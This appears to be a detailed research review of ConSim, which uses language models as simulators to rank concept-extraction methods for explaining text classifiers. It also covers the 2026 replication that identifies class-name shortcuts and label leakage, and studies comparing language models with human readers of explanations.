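### NMF first, PCA and SVD last

The main experiment used GPT-4o mini as the simulator and four datasets: biographies from ten occupations, two collections of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and tweets labelled with one of four emotions. The five task models included one version each of DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3 8B. For the other two, Poché and colleagues altered DistilBERT and T5 to set negative activations to zero, which made NMF possible, and trained them further on each task.

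The comparison also included a baseline called NoProjection, which skips concept extraction and treats each neuron in the layer as a concept. These were the overall results against the no-explanation baseline:

| Method | Rank | Win rate against no explanation | Average difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 65% | +7.6 |
| SAE | 2 | 57% | +3.9 |
| ICA | 2 | 57% | +3.5 |
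| Neurons as concepts | 4 | 53% | +2.1 |
| No explanation | 5 | – | – |
| PCA | 6 | 47% | −1.8 |
| SVD | 7 | 44% | −2.8 |

NMF's advantage is about one and a half more correct answers out of 20. PCA and SVD explanations were slightly worse than no explanation, which can happen because irrelevant words can make a simulator miss answers it would otherwise have gotten right.

The result least favorable to concept extraction is the small gap between NMF and single neurons. NMF won only 53% of the points in that comparison, and its average lead was 1.0 percentage point, or one extra correct answer in every five prompts. Single neurons provided most of NMF's gain over no explanation. On the altered version of DistilBERT, neurons ranked above NMF. One possible reason is that removing negative activations makes neurons more like NMF concepts, which can only add to one another.

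Poché and colleagues recommend NMF when activations are non-negative and SAEs when they aren't, and describe ICA as the simplest to apply. They think their results underestimate SAEs because they used a basic version without recent improvements. The ranking doesn't reflect that a developer would have to alter and retrain a network like DistilBERT before using NMF, and that the explanation would then describe the altered network.

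The ranking also varied between datasets. Every method ranked above the no-explanation baseline on the occupations dataset, but only NMF did on IMDB, one of the film-review datasets.

The number of experimental settings is 24,560 in the main text but 23,360 in the appendix. Another version of the paper has the smaller number in both places and leaves neurons out of its main results, so Poché and colleagues probably didn't update the appendix when they added neurons as a baseline. Running everything through OpenAI's service cost them about $7, much less than a study with people would cost.

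Either number overstates the amount of evidence, because the methods and prompts were tested repeatedly on the same texts. With 20 combinations of dataset and task model, five sets of texts for each combination and 20 evaluation texts per set, there were at most 2,000 distinct cases to predict. Poché and colleagues call most differences between methods statistically significant, but they used a t-test, which assumes independent results, and results from repeated tests on the same texts aren't independent.

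### Words beat labels

Lists of activating words ranked above o1's labels overall and on all four datasets. The labels ranked higher only for the unaltered version of T5. About half of the differences were statistically significant. According to the paper's text, the labels did worse than no explanation on half of the datasets, but the table of rankings shows this only for IMDB.

Poché and colleagues conclude that word lists are a sensible baseline because they take few resources to produce and need only the classifier. They don't conclude that word lists are better than any written description, and they didn't test the usual kind of description for SAE features. They expect those descriptions to be easier to interpret but to take more resources to produce.

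The way concepts are presented affects the test's results, including the ranking of extraction methods, but does not affect a concept-space metric. NMF came first and neurons fourth when concepts were presented as word lists, but NMF, SAEs and neurons tied for first when o1's labels were used. The labels may have hidden real differences between concept spaces because they described all of them with phrases from the same list.

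### Agreement between three simulators

Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This part covered occupations and emotions, the two altered task models, and prompts without local explanations. NMF ranked first with all three simulators. SAEs and neurons came second and third, in varying order, and ICA came fourth. PCA, SVD and the no-explanation baseline took the last three places. Word lists did better than o1's labels in every case.

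NMF's lead over no explanation was also larger in the smaller experiment, at 14.3 points for Flash and 15.7 for Pro. These figures can't be compared directly with the 7.6 points from the full experiment because the smaller one left out the film reviews.

The agreement among the three simulators suggests that the ranking isn't specific to GPT-4o mini. But they received the same prompts and were probably trained on similar text, so they may share a bias that people don't have.

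### Correlations with eleven metrics

Poché and colleagues also compared how the extraction methods rank by simulatability with how they rank on each of the eleven concept-space metrics. The table gives the rank correlations. For the three error measures, a positive value means that methods with smaller errors tended to have higher simulatability.

| Metric | Type | Correlation with simulatability |
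|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Faithfulness | 0.46 |
| Logit error | Faithfulness | 0.42 |
| Activation error | Faithfulness | 0.39 |
| Completeness | Faithfulness | 0.28 |
| Covariance | Complexity | 0.22 |
| Number of important concepts | Complexity | 0.20 |
| Share of important concepts | Complexity | 0.11 |
| Average similarity | Complexity | 0.07 |
| Number of concepts | Complexity | −0.08 |
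| Number of active concepts (L0) | Complexity | −0.38 |
| Share of active concepts | Complexity | −0.62 |

Poché and colleagues suggest that simulatability measures a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. All four faithfulness correlations are positive, which is consistent with this. But of the seven complexity measures, only the two that measure how many concepts are active have clearly negative correlations, and four have slightly positive ones. One of those four is the number of important concepts, which is the number a reader sees in the prompt. The results therefore don't show that shorter explanations are easier to use.

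Even the larger correlations are weak evidence, because they are based on only a handful of extraction methods. If six methods were ranked once on each measure, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With five methods, the two rankings would have to be identical. Repeating the comparison across datasets and prompts makes the estimates more stable but doesn't increase the number of methods compared.

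The methods also differ in several ways at once. Unlike PCA and SVD, NMF and SAEs produce sparse, non-negative concept values, so a correlation can't separate the effect of sparsity from that of non-negative values or anything else NMF and SAEs share. Poché and colleagues credit both properties for the success of NMF and SAEs, but ICA has neither and tied with SAEs for second place. A better test would change one property within a single method, for example by training SAEs that differ only in how strongly they are pushed towards sparsity.

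The correlations are evidence against choosing a method by a single metric. For a given number of concepts, SVD reconstructs the activations it was fitted to with the lowest squared error possible for a linear method, yet it ranked last.

### Real class names

The ranking combines prompts with real and anonymised class names, which hides the result that most limits the test. For the three best extraction methods, the table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to its no-explanation baseline:

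| Explanation | Real class names | Anonymised class names |
|---|---|---|
| Global, without examples (E1) | +1.7 | +15.0 |
| Global, with examples (E2) | −0.3 | +5.8 |
| Global and local, with examples (E3) | −0.5 | +4.4 |

With real names, GPT-4o mini did as well from the 20 examples alone as from the examples and explanations, and Poché and colleagues find no difference between any of the prompts. They suggest that the simulator classifies the texts itself and ignores the concepts. They also write that simulators don't understand the model they are supposed to predict, and argue that concept interpretation is the bottleneck.

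The explanations may also have contained little new information. Concept 4 links lawyer words to "attorney", an association any language model already makes. Concept 14 is less obvious and could correct a wrong association, but most concepts in the sample are like concept 4. The overall results can't show whether the simulator failed to use helpful information or was given none.

Either way, the test is much less sensitive when class names are visible. If removing the explanation does not change the score, swapping two of its word lists is unlikely to change it.

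With anonymised names, explanations clearly helped. A global explanation without examples was slightly more useful than 20 examples without an explanation, by 3.0 points. Adding local explanations to global ones didn't help, and the average score was 1.6 points lower with them.

However, an explanation in these prompts can raise the simulator's score without showing how the classifier works. If the concept next to "Class_0" has the words "surgery, surgeon, surgical", the simulator can infer that the label means "surgeon" and then classify the texts as usual. Half of the classifier's outputs are wrong, so a simulator that always gives the true class scores about 50%. Guessing among ten occupations scores about 10%, so working out the labels can add 40 points. The gain is 25 points with four emotions and zero with two classes of film review, where guessing also scores 50%.

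If the four datasets count equally, this strategy alone would add about 16 points on average, close to the 15.0 that explanations added in prompts without examples. This doesn't prove that the simulator used the strategy, but nearly all of the largest gain could have come from decoding the labels, without predicting any mistakes from the concepts. The strategy might also explain why NMF's lead was larger in the Gemini experiment, which had no film reviews. Poché and colleagues tested for this kind of leakage in a 2026 replication.

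### Earlier tests with people

In 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested people on a limited kind of simulation from concepts. Poché and colleagues later wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply simulatability to concept-based explanations, which isn't true if the claim is read broadly.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) had also tested concept explanations with people, in experiments meant to show that its method is useful in practice. The method uses NMF to find concepts in image classifiers. Poché and colleagues cite two other human evaluations of concepts but don't count them as simulatability studies.

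*ConSim* is more plausibly new in using language models as simulators for concept explanations, and in comparing so many combinations of extraction and interpretation under one protocol. Earlier work had used language models to test other kinds of explanation.

No human results support the ranking. Poché and colleagues present language models as an approximation that can help justify later studies with people, and they state that there is "no actual proof that the ranking would be similar" with human simulators. As a fairly small first check, researchers could give people the occupation task with NMF concepts, single neurons or no explanation, and see whether NMF still comes first and still leads neurons only narrowly.

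## The 2026 replication of ConSim

In September 2026, Antonin Poché and Fanny Jourdan, who wrote *ConSim* with three others, repeated its experiments with seven new colleagues. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recovers the main pattern of the original ranking but identifies two ways a simulator can score well without learning anything about the task model. If the prompt contains the real class names, the simulator can classify the texts itself. If generic labels replace the names, an explanation can raise the score just by revealing what the labels stand for.

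### What changed

| | 2025 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Task models | five per dataset | one existing classifier per dataset |
| Datasets | four | six |
| Explanations | concepts | concepts, attributions and rationales |
| Main simulator | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-3.5-9B |
| Other simulators | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 |
| Random selections of 40 texts (seeds) | 5 | 50 |
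| Predictions per request | 20 | 1 |

The extra seeds make the scores less coarse. Poché and colleagues average results over groups of five seeds, so each score covers 100 predictions instead of 20. The project used 590 hours of computing on H100 chips.

The new task models can have negative activations, which rules out NMF. Poché and colleagues replaced it with Semi-NMF, which requires the concept values to be non-negative but lets the directions have any sign. Semi-NMF also removes the need to alter and retrain a network before explaining it.

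Poché and colleagues kept the biographies and both collections of film reviews, replaced the tweets with another emotion dataset, and added news articles (AG News) and GoEmotions, which has 28 labels. The biographies now had 28 occupations as well. From each of these two lists, they picked groups of three classes that the classifier often confuses, such as dentist, physician and surgeon, or anger, annoyance and neutral. This gave four groups of occupations and two of emotions, which make ten settings together with the other four datasets. The settings count equally in most averages, so the biographies have four times the weight of the news articles in those averages.

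The replication also covers two kinds of explanation that don't use concepts. Attributions score the words in each learning example. Rationales are written justifications of the output, which a small language model writes here because the classifiers can't. Poché and colleagues tried ten attribution methods and two rationale writers and found no significant differences within either group. They used the top-ranked member to represent each group, LIME for attributions and Qwen3.5-2B for rationales.

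### The ranking held in outline

With prompts rebuilt to match the originals, SAEs ranked first, followed by ICA and Semi-NMF. All three ranked above the no-explanation baseline, and PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom. NMF had ranked first in 2025, but Poché and colleagues don't interpret such changes in rank, because the task models and extraction methods had changed too.

They then revised the prompts in three ways. Each learning example now appears with its output and explanation, words such as "Highly supportive" replace the plus and minus signs, and the simulator predicts one text per request. Scores rose significantly for eight of the ten kinds of prompt. Because they made all three changes at once, the results don't show which ones helped, or whether words work better than signs. Signs had worked better in the original study's preliminary tests.

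Scores in the old and new formats correlated at .87. That figure may overstate how well the ranking of methods was preserved, because it appears to cover matched configurations from all the datasets, and some datasets are easier in any format. The ranking itself is more direct evidence, and SAEs, Semi-NMF and ICA were the top three methods in both formats.

The agreement with the original study is reassuring, though two of its authors also ran the replication. But most of the visible difference between the methods' scores came from prompts with anonymised class names. When the prompts used real names, all the concept methods' scores overlapped heavily with one another and with the baseline.

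### Scoring 0.7 from class names alone

As in the original experiments, the task model had misclassified half of the texts. On average, the score is therefore:

simulatability = ½ × (share of correct outputs reproduced) + ½ × (share of errors reproduced)

A simulator that always gives the true class therefore scores 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator would have to reproduce every correct output and 40% of the errors. If it reproduced only 90% of the correct outputs, it would have to reproduce half of the errors.

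On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when the prompt contained only a task description and the class names. The prompt included no explanations or task-model outputs, so the simulators couldn't have learned the task model's mistakes from it.

A likely reason is that the simulator and the task model make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. The task models in the replication are mostly small classifiers, but they could share errors with the simulator for a similar reason. If a surgeon's biography mainly describes general medical practice, the classifier and the simulator might both answer "physician". Some of the datasets' labels may also be wrong. The classifier's "error" would then be the sensible answer,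 and a simulator would match it without knowing anything about the classifier.

Balancing correct and incorrect outputs is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seemed. The 50% limit holds only for a simulator that predicts the true classes on its own. A simulator that makes some of the same mistakes as the task model can score well above 50% without help from the explanation.

On IMDB, with no learning examples, all four simulators gave the true sentiment of more than 90% of the reviews. They agreed with the task model on only 45% to 53%, even when the prompt included explanations. An explanation that revealed the task model's mistakes could have raised agreement by almost 50 points, but none of the explanations tested produced a gain close to that.

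### The shortcut hypothesis

Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators' predictions depend mainly on task priors, and that explanations change them only slightly. They call this the shortcut hypothesis. To test how general the pattern is, they compared each kind of explanation with its matching baseline, using real class names and all four simulators. In the table, "higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences.

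| Explanation added | Qwen-3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global concepts, no examples | higher | higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Global concepts, with examples | higher | no clear difference | higher | lower |
| Global and local concepts | higher | higher | higher | lower |
| Attributions | higher | no clear difference | no clear difference | lower |
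| Rationales | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | lower |

For the first three simulators, concepts generally added only one to three percentage points to average scores of about 64% to 68%. The original experiments found no difference with real class names, so the larger sample probably revealed an effect too small to detect before.

The predictions also changed little between prompts. Averaged over all settings, any two kinds of prompt, including the one with only class names, led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of texts. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 agreed with one another on about 85% of their predictions.

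Poché and colleagues wanted to rule out that all the explanations were equally uninformative, so they looked at the prompts for dentists, physicians and surgeons. The first concept displayed for "dentist" depended on the extraction method:

- With SVD, it was "Scholarship, scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", marked as counting against the class.
- With an SAE, it was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified, registry", marked as supporting it.

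The second looks like a far better explanation of "dentist", yet both methods had an average score of .712 on these three classes.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a concept can fit its class without being informative. Any language model already associates teeth with dentists. The SVD concept, which also counted in favour of "physician", is less obvious and could even help predict the classifier's mistakes, since a reader who relied on it would expect some dentists with academic careers to be labelled as physicians. The equal scores may mean that the simulator used neither explanation, or that the clear one added no new information while the odd one was more useful than it seems. Across all the settings with real names, SAEs still beat each of the other concept methods significantly, by 1.3 to 1.8 points on average.

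The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, where the classes are hard to tell apart even for the classifier, which has an F1 score of 0.541. Simulators also did worse there without explanations. This fits the shortcut hypothesis, since a simulator that can't solve the task easily has more reason to use other information. But a low baseline also leaves more room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

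normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Dividing the gain in accuracy by the largest possible gain gives 0.10 for a rise from 50% to 55% and 0.25 for a rise from 80% to 85%. Calculating this ratio for each dataset would show whether explanations on GoEmotions achieved a larger share of the possible gain. GoEmotions contributed only two groups of three classes, so it can't establish a general link between gains and difficulty.

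Llama-3.1-8B reversed the pattern, scoring lower with every kind of explanation than with none. It also agreed with the task model less than the other simulators did. Poché and colleagues suggest that it may be less capable, and note that the results are much more consistent if they exclude it as a failed simulator. Excluding it is reasonable, but a researcher who drops simulators after seeing their results could also drop evidence that the explanations are confusing.

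Separate evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B has trouble using labels in ways that contradict their names. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave the instruction-tuned version eight film reviews with the positive and negative labels swapped. On new reviews from two datasets, it followed the swapped labels only 52% to 53% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Simulating a classifier that is wrong half the time also requires using labels that contradict their names, though in a less regular pattern. This difficulty can't fully explain the reversal, since Krishna Kumar found it in seven other models of up to 12 billion parameters, including earlier models from the same families as Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4.

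The wording of the original prompt doesn't explain why explanations helped so little. That prompt didn't mention a second classifier to imitate, so Poché and colleagues tested Qwen with a version that explicitly asks it to reproduce another classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree". Scores generally fell, possibly because the instruction made Qwen depart from its own answer more often, but on the wrong texts.

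### An explanation that only names the classes

The original study anonymised the classes to block this shortcut, but explanations could still raise scores by revealing the hidden names. To demonstrate this, Poché and colleagues built a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which every concept is the name of a class. The explanation is redundant when the simulator sees the real names, but when "surgeon" is anonymised as "Class_0", it links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon", so the simulator can translate the labels and classify the texts as usual. The baseline reveals nothing about how the task model distinguishes surgeons from physicians, because the same translation would work for any classifier with the same classes.

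Classes-as-concepts scored within 0.2 points of the no-explanation baseline with real names. With anonymised names, it scored significantly higher than every other method, beating the baseline by 13.8 points on average and SAEs, the next best method, by 2.2.

These two differences imply that SAE explanations added about 11.6 points to anonymised prompts, or 84% of what the translation alone added. With real names, which need no translation, concepts added only one to three points. So most of the improvement under anonymisation probably came from working out what the labels meant, as the score for guessing in the original experiments suggested. Some of it may reflect information about the task model, but the score can't separate the two.

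Replacing class names inside the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because any explanation good enough to describe a class is likely to identify it.

Simulatability researchers have long been concerned about leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score for written explanations that controls for how much an explanation directly reveals the output. Withholding explanations during the test prevents that kind of leakage, but a simulator that has learned that "Class_0" means "surgeon" can still use this information on every new text.

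### Word lists and written labels

The original experiments did not test whether labels that a language model writes for each concept would do better than lists of top words. In the replication, with Qwen as the simulator, top words scored significantly higher than labels in five of the six kinds of concept prompt. In the sixth, the anonymised prompt with a global explanation and no examples, the two scored about the same.

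The two problems make it hard to conclude that word lists communicate concepts better than written labels do. With real class names, explanations affected the predictions so little that a statistically significant difference between two ways of wording them may be too small to matter. With anonymised names, a list that includes "surgeon, surgery, surgical" may score higher than a label such as "patient care" because it identifies the class more plainly.

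Leakage doesn't fully explain the result either. It should matter most when the simulator has no examples to learn the labels from, but word lists had no advantage there, perhaps because both formats revealed the classes well enough. The result supports using top words as a simple baseline in this test, as Poché and colleagues do, but it is weak evidence about which format conveys more of the task model's reasoning.

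### Did the simulators ignore the explanations?

Poché and colleagues do not claim this, because the explanations may have contained little new information. They think it is more plausible that the protocol has a shared weakness than that each method failed separately, because the gains were small for three kinds of explanation and three simulators. But every kind of explanation described the same classifiers on the same familiar tasks, so all could have lacked new information for the same reason.

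Identical scores don't prove that an explanation went unused, because it could correct five predictions out of 100 and make five correct ones wrong. A direct test would be to give the simulator explanations of a different classifier with the same classes. If its predictions changed no more than they would after a rewording that kept the meaning, the simulator probably wasn't using the content.

The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering. Poché and colleagues warn that their findings might not apply to larger or better models. Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that a stronger simulator isn't enough by itself.

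Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Opus could inspect the model with one of three tools that read activations, including one that listed the most active SAE features with their descriptions. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone, and results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

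The tools affected Opus's answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. *ConSim* explanations mark which concepts count for or against each class, so the result doesn't directly apply to them, but it shows that capable models can use explanations without benefiting overall.

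In experiments by Mayne and colleagues, five language models predicted how another model would answer a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease, based on its answer to a similar question that differed in one or two details, such as age. Adding the other model's own explanation of that first answer raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model, which is a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The typical gain for concepts in the replication, two points over a baseline of 65%, is a normalised gain of about 6%.

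So language models don't ignore explanations in general. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations on inputs similar to those the explanations described, and used some larger predictor models than the replication did. They also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those another model wrote about the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. That may be one reason the rationales did so poorly for Poché and colleagues, whose classifiers needed another model to write their rationales.

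### Recommendations for automated tests

Poché and colleagues draw five recommendations from the two problems:

- Include more of the task model's errors than would occur naturally. A simulator that solves the task will match most correct outputs anyway, so errors are where knowledge of this particular model can raise the score.
- Add a baseline that only leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts, whenever the classes are anonymous. A method that can't beat it may owe its score to the same leak.
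- Use several simulators, report each one's results separately and prefer better models. With Llama-3.1-8B alone, the conclusion would have been that explanations do harm.
- Use enough seeds for stable scores, and report the size of each difference as well as its significance. With enough data, even a gain of one point can be significant.
- Choose tasks that are new to the simulator or difficult to solve from the meaning of the class names, so that the task prior gives less help.

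The first recommendation is incomplete, because more errors won't make the test harder if the simulator already makes the same ones. Researchers could check for this by scoring the class-names-only prompt separately on the errors. They could also use one set of simulators to find errors that language models don't reproduce on their own, then test explanations of those errors with different simulators.

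Comparing a score with the leakage baseline shows how much of the score requires no understanding of the model. For a similar reason, Chen proposes reporting each score for a description of a single feature beside the best score that a rule can get without reading the description.

The last recommendation addresses the cause of the first problem most directly, but the replication didn't fully follow it. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators' training data surely included the tasks or enough information about the words to solve them. Colin and colleagues came closer to following the recommendation in their study with people, which used a leaf classifier whose classes were unfamiliar to participants. A comparable text task for a language model might be to sort documents by a rule the experimenters invented. The class names would reveal nothing about the rule, so the experimenters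 wouldn't need to hide them or worry that an explanation would leak them.

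## Whether language models can stand in for human readers

A simulator that makes good use of an explanation may still use it differently from a person. Poché and colleagues had no human results to check their ranking against. When other researchers gave people and language models the same tests of explanations, the models often ranked kinds of explanation in roughly the same order as people did, but in one study they rarely matched people's individual answers much better than chance. None of these studies compared people and models on complete concept-based explanations.

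### Three kinds of agreement

A language model can agree with people by giving the same answer to each question, by ranking explanation methods in the same order, or by gaining the same amount of accuracy from an explanation. One kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. Suppose a person and two language models predict a classifier's yes-or-no output for the same 100 texts, and get this many right:

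| | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| SAE concepts | 66 | 81 | 69 |
| NMF concepts | 70 | 82 | 67 |

Model A's scores put the three conditions in the same order as the person's. But NMF concepts add only 2 correct answers for the model, compared with 10 for the person. Without an explanation, the model gets 20 more texts right than the person, so their answers must differ on at least 20 texts.

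Model B could give the same answer as the person on at least 97 texts in every condition. It still ranks SAEs above NMF, because differing from the person on three texts in each condition is enough to reverse a gap of four.

Identical scores don't guarantee identical answers either, since a model and a person can be wrong on different texts.

A developer choosing between extraction methods needs a model that ranks them as people would. To decide whether to show an explanation at all, the developer also needs to know how much it helps people. Agreement on individual answers matters most when a model replaces people who judge items one at a time, for example by deciding whether a text fits a feature's description.

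### From one human study to five

*ConSim* (Poché and colleagues) relies on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) for evidence that language models can approximate people. De Bona and colleagues repeated one user study with language models. The study varied two factors with two options each, and they tested whether the models' answers showed the same effects as people's.

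Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe the work of De Bona and colleagues as the first proof of concept for studies of explanations. They object that it covered one study in one domain, and that De Bona and colleagues did not consider their models representative of the frontier. Reproducing an effect also doesn't show that a model would rank several methods as people do, and the ranking in *ConSim* requires this.

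Kenny and colleagues therefore tested 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, on adapted versions of five human studies:

- **Teaching.** People learned to make predictions about blood alcohol from examples with causal explanations, counterfactual explanations or neither.
- **Reliance.** People predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some worked alone, while others had an AI's advice with either a list of important features or two similar cases.
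- **Engagement.** People rated how likely they were to see a recommended film, given different explanations for the recommendation.
- **Model improvement.** Seventy healthcare professionals edited a classifier's training data with help from one of three explanation dashboards.
- **Recourse.** People imagined that a lender had rejected their loan application, then rated their willingness to carry out plans that would get it approved.

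To compare a model's ranking with the human one, they used Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of conditions, and d is the difference between a condition's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

| Study | Conditions ranked | Average ρ of the 14 models (95% interval) | Lowest and highest model |
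|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 3 | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) | −0.50 and 1.00 |
| Reliance | 3 | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) | 0.50 and 1.00 |
| Engagement | 6 | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) | 0.41 and 0.90 |
| Model improvement | 3 | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) | −0.50 and 1.00 |
| Recourse | – | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) | 0.15 and 0.76 |

Three of the studies rank only three conditions, so without ties ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A value of 0.5 means the model swapped two neighbouring conditions, and a random order would do at least that well half the time. An exact match is better evidence, since a random order would match only a sixth of the time. In the teaching study, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, compared with the two or three expected by chance. However, the models were trained on similar text, so their results aren't 14 independent tests.

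The recourse figures measure how consistently each model gave higher ratings to plans that required smaller changes. People in the original study showed this pattern only moderately, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 isn't necessarily more like them than one with 0.50.

The intervals also treat the human ranking as fixed, so they reflect variation in the models' answers but not in people's. In the original teaching study, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. Those results are close enough that another group of people might have produced a different order.

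The correlation, averaged over the five studies, ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Newer models weren't reliably better stand-ins. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly on teaching and reliance but scored −0.50 on model improvement. A model's agreement with people on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on another.

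In the second part of the reliance study, people sorted biographies into five occupations, much like the running example from *ConSim*. Kenny and colleagues kept this part out of their main results because the models were already so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers. For this reason, they advise extra caution with text classification, which *ConSim* uses throughout.

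### When a model keeps the human order

Kenny and colleagues also work out when a model's ranking will match the human one. Let μ_H be people's average score with explanation i and μ_M the model's, so that the model's error is:

ε(i) = μ_M(i) − μ_H(i)

The model is certain to rank explanations i and j in the same order as people if:

|ε(i) − ε(j)| < |μ_H(i) − μ_H(j)|

A model can make large errors and still rank two explanations in the same order as humans, because any error common to both scores cancels out. In the example above, Model A scores 20 points too high without an explanation and 12 points too high with NMF concepts. These errors differ by 8 points, less than the human gap of 10, so Model A preserves the human order. Model B scores 3 points too high with SAEs and 3 too low with NMF. Its errors differ by 6 points, more than the human gap of 4, so it reverses the order.

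The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since errors that widen the human gap can't reverse the order, however large they are. Checking the condition for a new explanation method also requires human results, which are needed to calculate the errors.

The formula suggests that comparisons are safest when two explanations differ greatly in their effect on people, because the model's errors can then vary more without changing the order. Kenny and colleagues found some support for this in 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies. More of the 14 models tended to reproduce a pair's order when the human gap was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The pairs aren't independent, since many share a condition.

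Their argument assumes that the explanations differ in structure, as a counterfactual explanation differs from no explanation. Most comparisons in *ConSim* are between word lists that have the same format and differ only in extraction method. NMF beat single neurons by one percentage point with GPT-4o mini. If the gap is that small for people too, a slight difference in the model's errors could reverse the ranking.

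Collecting more answers from the model makes its ranking more stable, but a stable ranking can still differ from people's. With 100 samples, an average of 93.4% of pairwise comparisons came out the same way as in the full data, and with 300 samples the average was 96.7%. These percentages measure how well a small sample reproduces the model's own ranking.

### Predicting the same answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and language models the same prediction task. The reader sees a yes-or-no question with a language model's answer, then predicts that model's answer to a follow-up question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a sports car. The reader predicts once without an explanation and once with the model's explanation of its first answer.

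The 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers with 61.4% accuracy before seeing explanations and 63.4% after. That is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could be due to chance or to seeing the questions a second time. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale.

Two language models, which Hong and Roth call judges, appeared to benefit far more. Explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15.

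These gains aren't comparable with the human gain, because people had to guess when they didn't know the answer, while the model judges could decline to answer and were marked wrong when they did. An explanation could raise a judge's score simply by leading it to answer more often. With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by about 17 points when declined questions counted as wrong, but by only about 3 points on the questions it answered. The smaller figure is close to the human gain of 2 points. This comparison is still rough, because GPT-4.1 answered more questions with the explanations than without them, and the additional questions may have been harder.

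On individual questions, the judges were poor substitutes for people. On average across the kinds of follow-up question, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as people 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, and GPT-4.1 did so 57% of the time in both cases. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Hong and Roth don't say how they treated declined questions here, and counting them as mismatches would have lowered the figures.

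Explanations also helped people and GPT-4.1 most on different types of questions. People gained most, 6 points, on follow-up questions that included extra background facts. With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1 gained least on these questions, only 1 to 2 points, because it already predicted at least 80% of them correctly without an explanation. A researcher who used GPT-4.1 to find where explanations are useful would have overlooked the questions where they seemed to help people most.

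### Agreement on ratings and features

Researchers also ask language models to rate explanations, which is simpler than testing what the models can predict. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) compared ratings and predictions from 38 people, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. The task was to classify irises as one of two species from four measurements. Some flowers came with a LIME explanation, some with similar examples and some with no explanation. After each flower, the people and models rated the explanation, or the lack of one, from 1 to 5 for understandability, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness.

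People, GPT-4o and Mistral all rated having either kind of explanation significantly higher than having none. Having an explanation made a significant difference to accuracy for people and Mistral, but not for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's ratings are poor evidence that an explanation helped.

Noticing that an explanation is missing is also an easy test. Judging which explanation is better is harder. GPT-4o's ratings of LIME and the similar examples differed significantly on all five qualities, while people's ratings did not differ significantly on any.

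Part of the reason is that GPT-4o's ratings hardly varied. Wang and colleagues ran each model 38 times to match the number of people, but runs of one model don't differ in knowledge and attention the way 38 people do. When ratings barely vary, even a tiny difference between two explanations becomes statistically significant. The F statistic, which compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, was 5,385 for GPT-4o's ratings of understandability and 23 for people's.

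The closest match with people comes from a much narrower task. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to train SAEs that reduces feature absorption. The paper used a detection test, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, to check that the features remained interpretable. In a user study, the judge's answers matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74.

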